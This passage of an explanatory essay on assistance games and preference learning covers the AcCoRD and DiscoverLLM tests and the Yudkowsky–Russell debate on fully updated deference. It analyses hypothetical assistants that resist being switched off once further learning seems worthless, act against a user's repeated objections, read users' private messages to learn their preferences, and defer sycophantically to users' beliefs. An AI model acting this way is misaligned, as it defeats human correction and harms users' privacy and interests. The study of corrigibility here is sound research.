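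Another test, *AcCoRD* (2026), includes preferences that a simulated user forms only when the agent mentions a relevant feature. For example, a runner might not know that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates until she sees a pair. In the shopping tasks, five models given a standard prompt scored 0.09 to 0.23 out of 1 on these preferences and 0.71 to 0.80 on preferences the user already had but had not mentioned. In the travel tasks, the models scored 0.38 to 0.66 on these newly formed preferences, and some models scored even lower on preferences that no available option could satisfy. The simulated users would not reveal a newly formed preference in answer to a general question, so asking more questions could not have solved the problem alone.

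An assistant that helps someone form a preference also has some influence over what that preference becomes. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) assumes that users already lean towards certain wishes, which become definite when an assistant suggests suitable options. It acknowledges that some people may have no initial direction and build their wishes entirely through the interaction. Showing such a user three tidy folders and no cluttered one might partly create the preference the assistant then satisfies. Δ measures gains by the user's own preferences, so it doesn't determine which preferences the assistant should have helped her form.

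### The problem of fully updated deference

Unlike the assistant in the off-switch game, a real assistant might have the option to keep running, learn more about the user, and then act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this option undermines the attempt to make machines accept correction by keeping them uncertain. His objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports his exchange about it with Stuart Russell.

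Suppose a user wants her folder reorganised, either by client or by project, and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. The right layout is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. If she stops the assistant, she will do the job by hand, which is worth 6 rather than 10 because it takes up her afternoon. The assistant could learn the right layout by watching how she uses the files, but the delay would take 1 off the value of the result.

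| Assistant's plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Guess a layout | 5 |
| Let her stop it | 6 |
| Watch her first, then reorganise | 9 |

The assistant would rather let her stop it than guess. If it can watch her first, it prefers to keep running. After watching her, it values its own work at 10 and hers at 6, so it has no reason left to defer.

Yudkowsky adds that a machine stops learning when it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it hasn't become certain. It then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs, as if it had a fixed objective. A capable machine can foresee this point, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

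In the folder example, this is good for the user, who gets 9 instead of 6. But suppose a court has ordered her employer to preserve the folder exactly as it is. Reorganising it is now worth −20, and stopping is worth 0. If the assistant's prior contains only the two layouts, it will watch her, choose one and reorganise the folder, however often she objects.

Russell replies that this kind of failure requires a prior that gives the truth zero probability. With a broader prior, the machine would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He also argues that continuing to observe is itself an action, so if observing might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the machine has reason to let people stop it. And if a slightly wrong objective gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than on their own.

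On this view, the problem is a misspecified prior, and a machine that refuses to be switched off may be right to refuse if its beliefs are sound. But designers wanted people to be able to correct the machine in case its beliefs were not sound. If uncertainty keeps the machine correctable only while it has more to learn, designers still need a method of learning preferences that eventually reaches the right answer. Yudkowsky expects that any rule people currently know how to state would, after all its updating, leave the machine with an average objective far from what people value.

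Defenders can still hope that this end point is far off. When mistakes are serious, even a small doubt justifies a lot of learning. An assistant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an error that does 50,000 units of harm should accept a delay that does up to 5 units of harm to rule it out. But if it misreads what the user's behaviour shows about her preferences, more observation may only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

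It is also unclear how to build such a machine with current methods, because two models can behave alike in training even if only one represents its uncertainty. Russell notes that this difficulty applies to deep learning in particular, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that designers can program directly.

### How far individual variation answers the argument

Individual variation delays full updating because the assistant has to learn about each new user separately. Suppose asking is worthwhile only when Δ exceeds 0.02. If a user's estimate stays at 1, the assistant will stop asking after five observations. If she then brings it a different kind of task, with a correlation of 0.5 to the old one, Δ returns to at least 0.053 and the assistant has reason to ask again. New circumstances, such as a call from an auditor that morning, can have the same effect.

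The renewed incentive is not guaranteed, however. If the user's preference is stable and the task recurs, Δ keeps falling towards zero. In the earlier example with changing preferences, Δ settled at 0.025, which is enough to justify a question that costs 0.02 but not one that costs 0.03. If the user's tastes changed more slowly, even the 0.02 question would not be justified. New tasks help only if the assistant recognises that they are new, and the assistants in the study by Li and colleagues often applied old preferences in the wrong context.

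Variation between people also gives an assistant little reason to ask about possibilities that its prior leaves out. In the main example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only what colour people would like. Because people differ in their favourite colours, it has a reason to ask each new person about colour, but it never has a reason to ask whether they want paperclips, however many people it meets.

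Finally, uncertainty about a user gives the assistant a reason to get information, and it may be able to do so without asking her. Suppose it can make 12 observations by reading her private messages and counts no penalty for doing so. The observations are worth 0.053 on average, the fall in Δ from 0.083 to 0.030. Asking every user would be worth 0.063, which is 0.083 minus a penalty of 0.02 for asking. But the assistant can do better by reading everyone's messages first and asking only the users it is still unsure about. The more people differ, the more it usually gains from reading.

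An assistant that properly served the user would weigh whatever she loses by having it read her messages against the benefit of reading them. Wang and colleagues count a similar loss when their agent asks a question, since the answer may disclose something sensitive. But people differ in how much they value privacy, so the assistant would have to find out how much this user minds before reading her messages.

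Knowing more about a user can also distort an assistant's answers. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents without memory gave in to users' existing beliefs in 19.3% of tests designed to detect this, compared with about 37.5% to 44.9% for agents with memory. Reading a user's messages could also make the assistant less willing to accept her objections, because it would be more certain of its beliefs about her.
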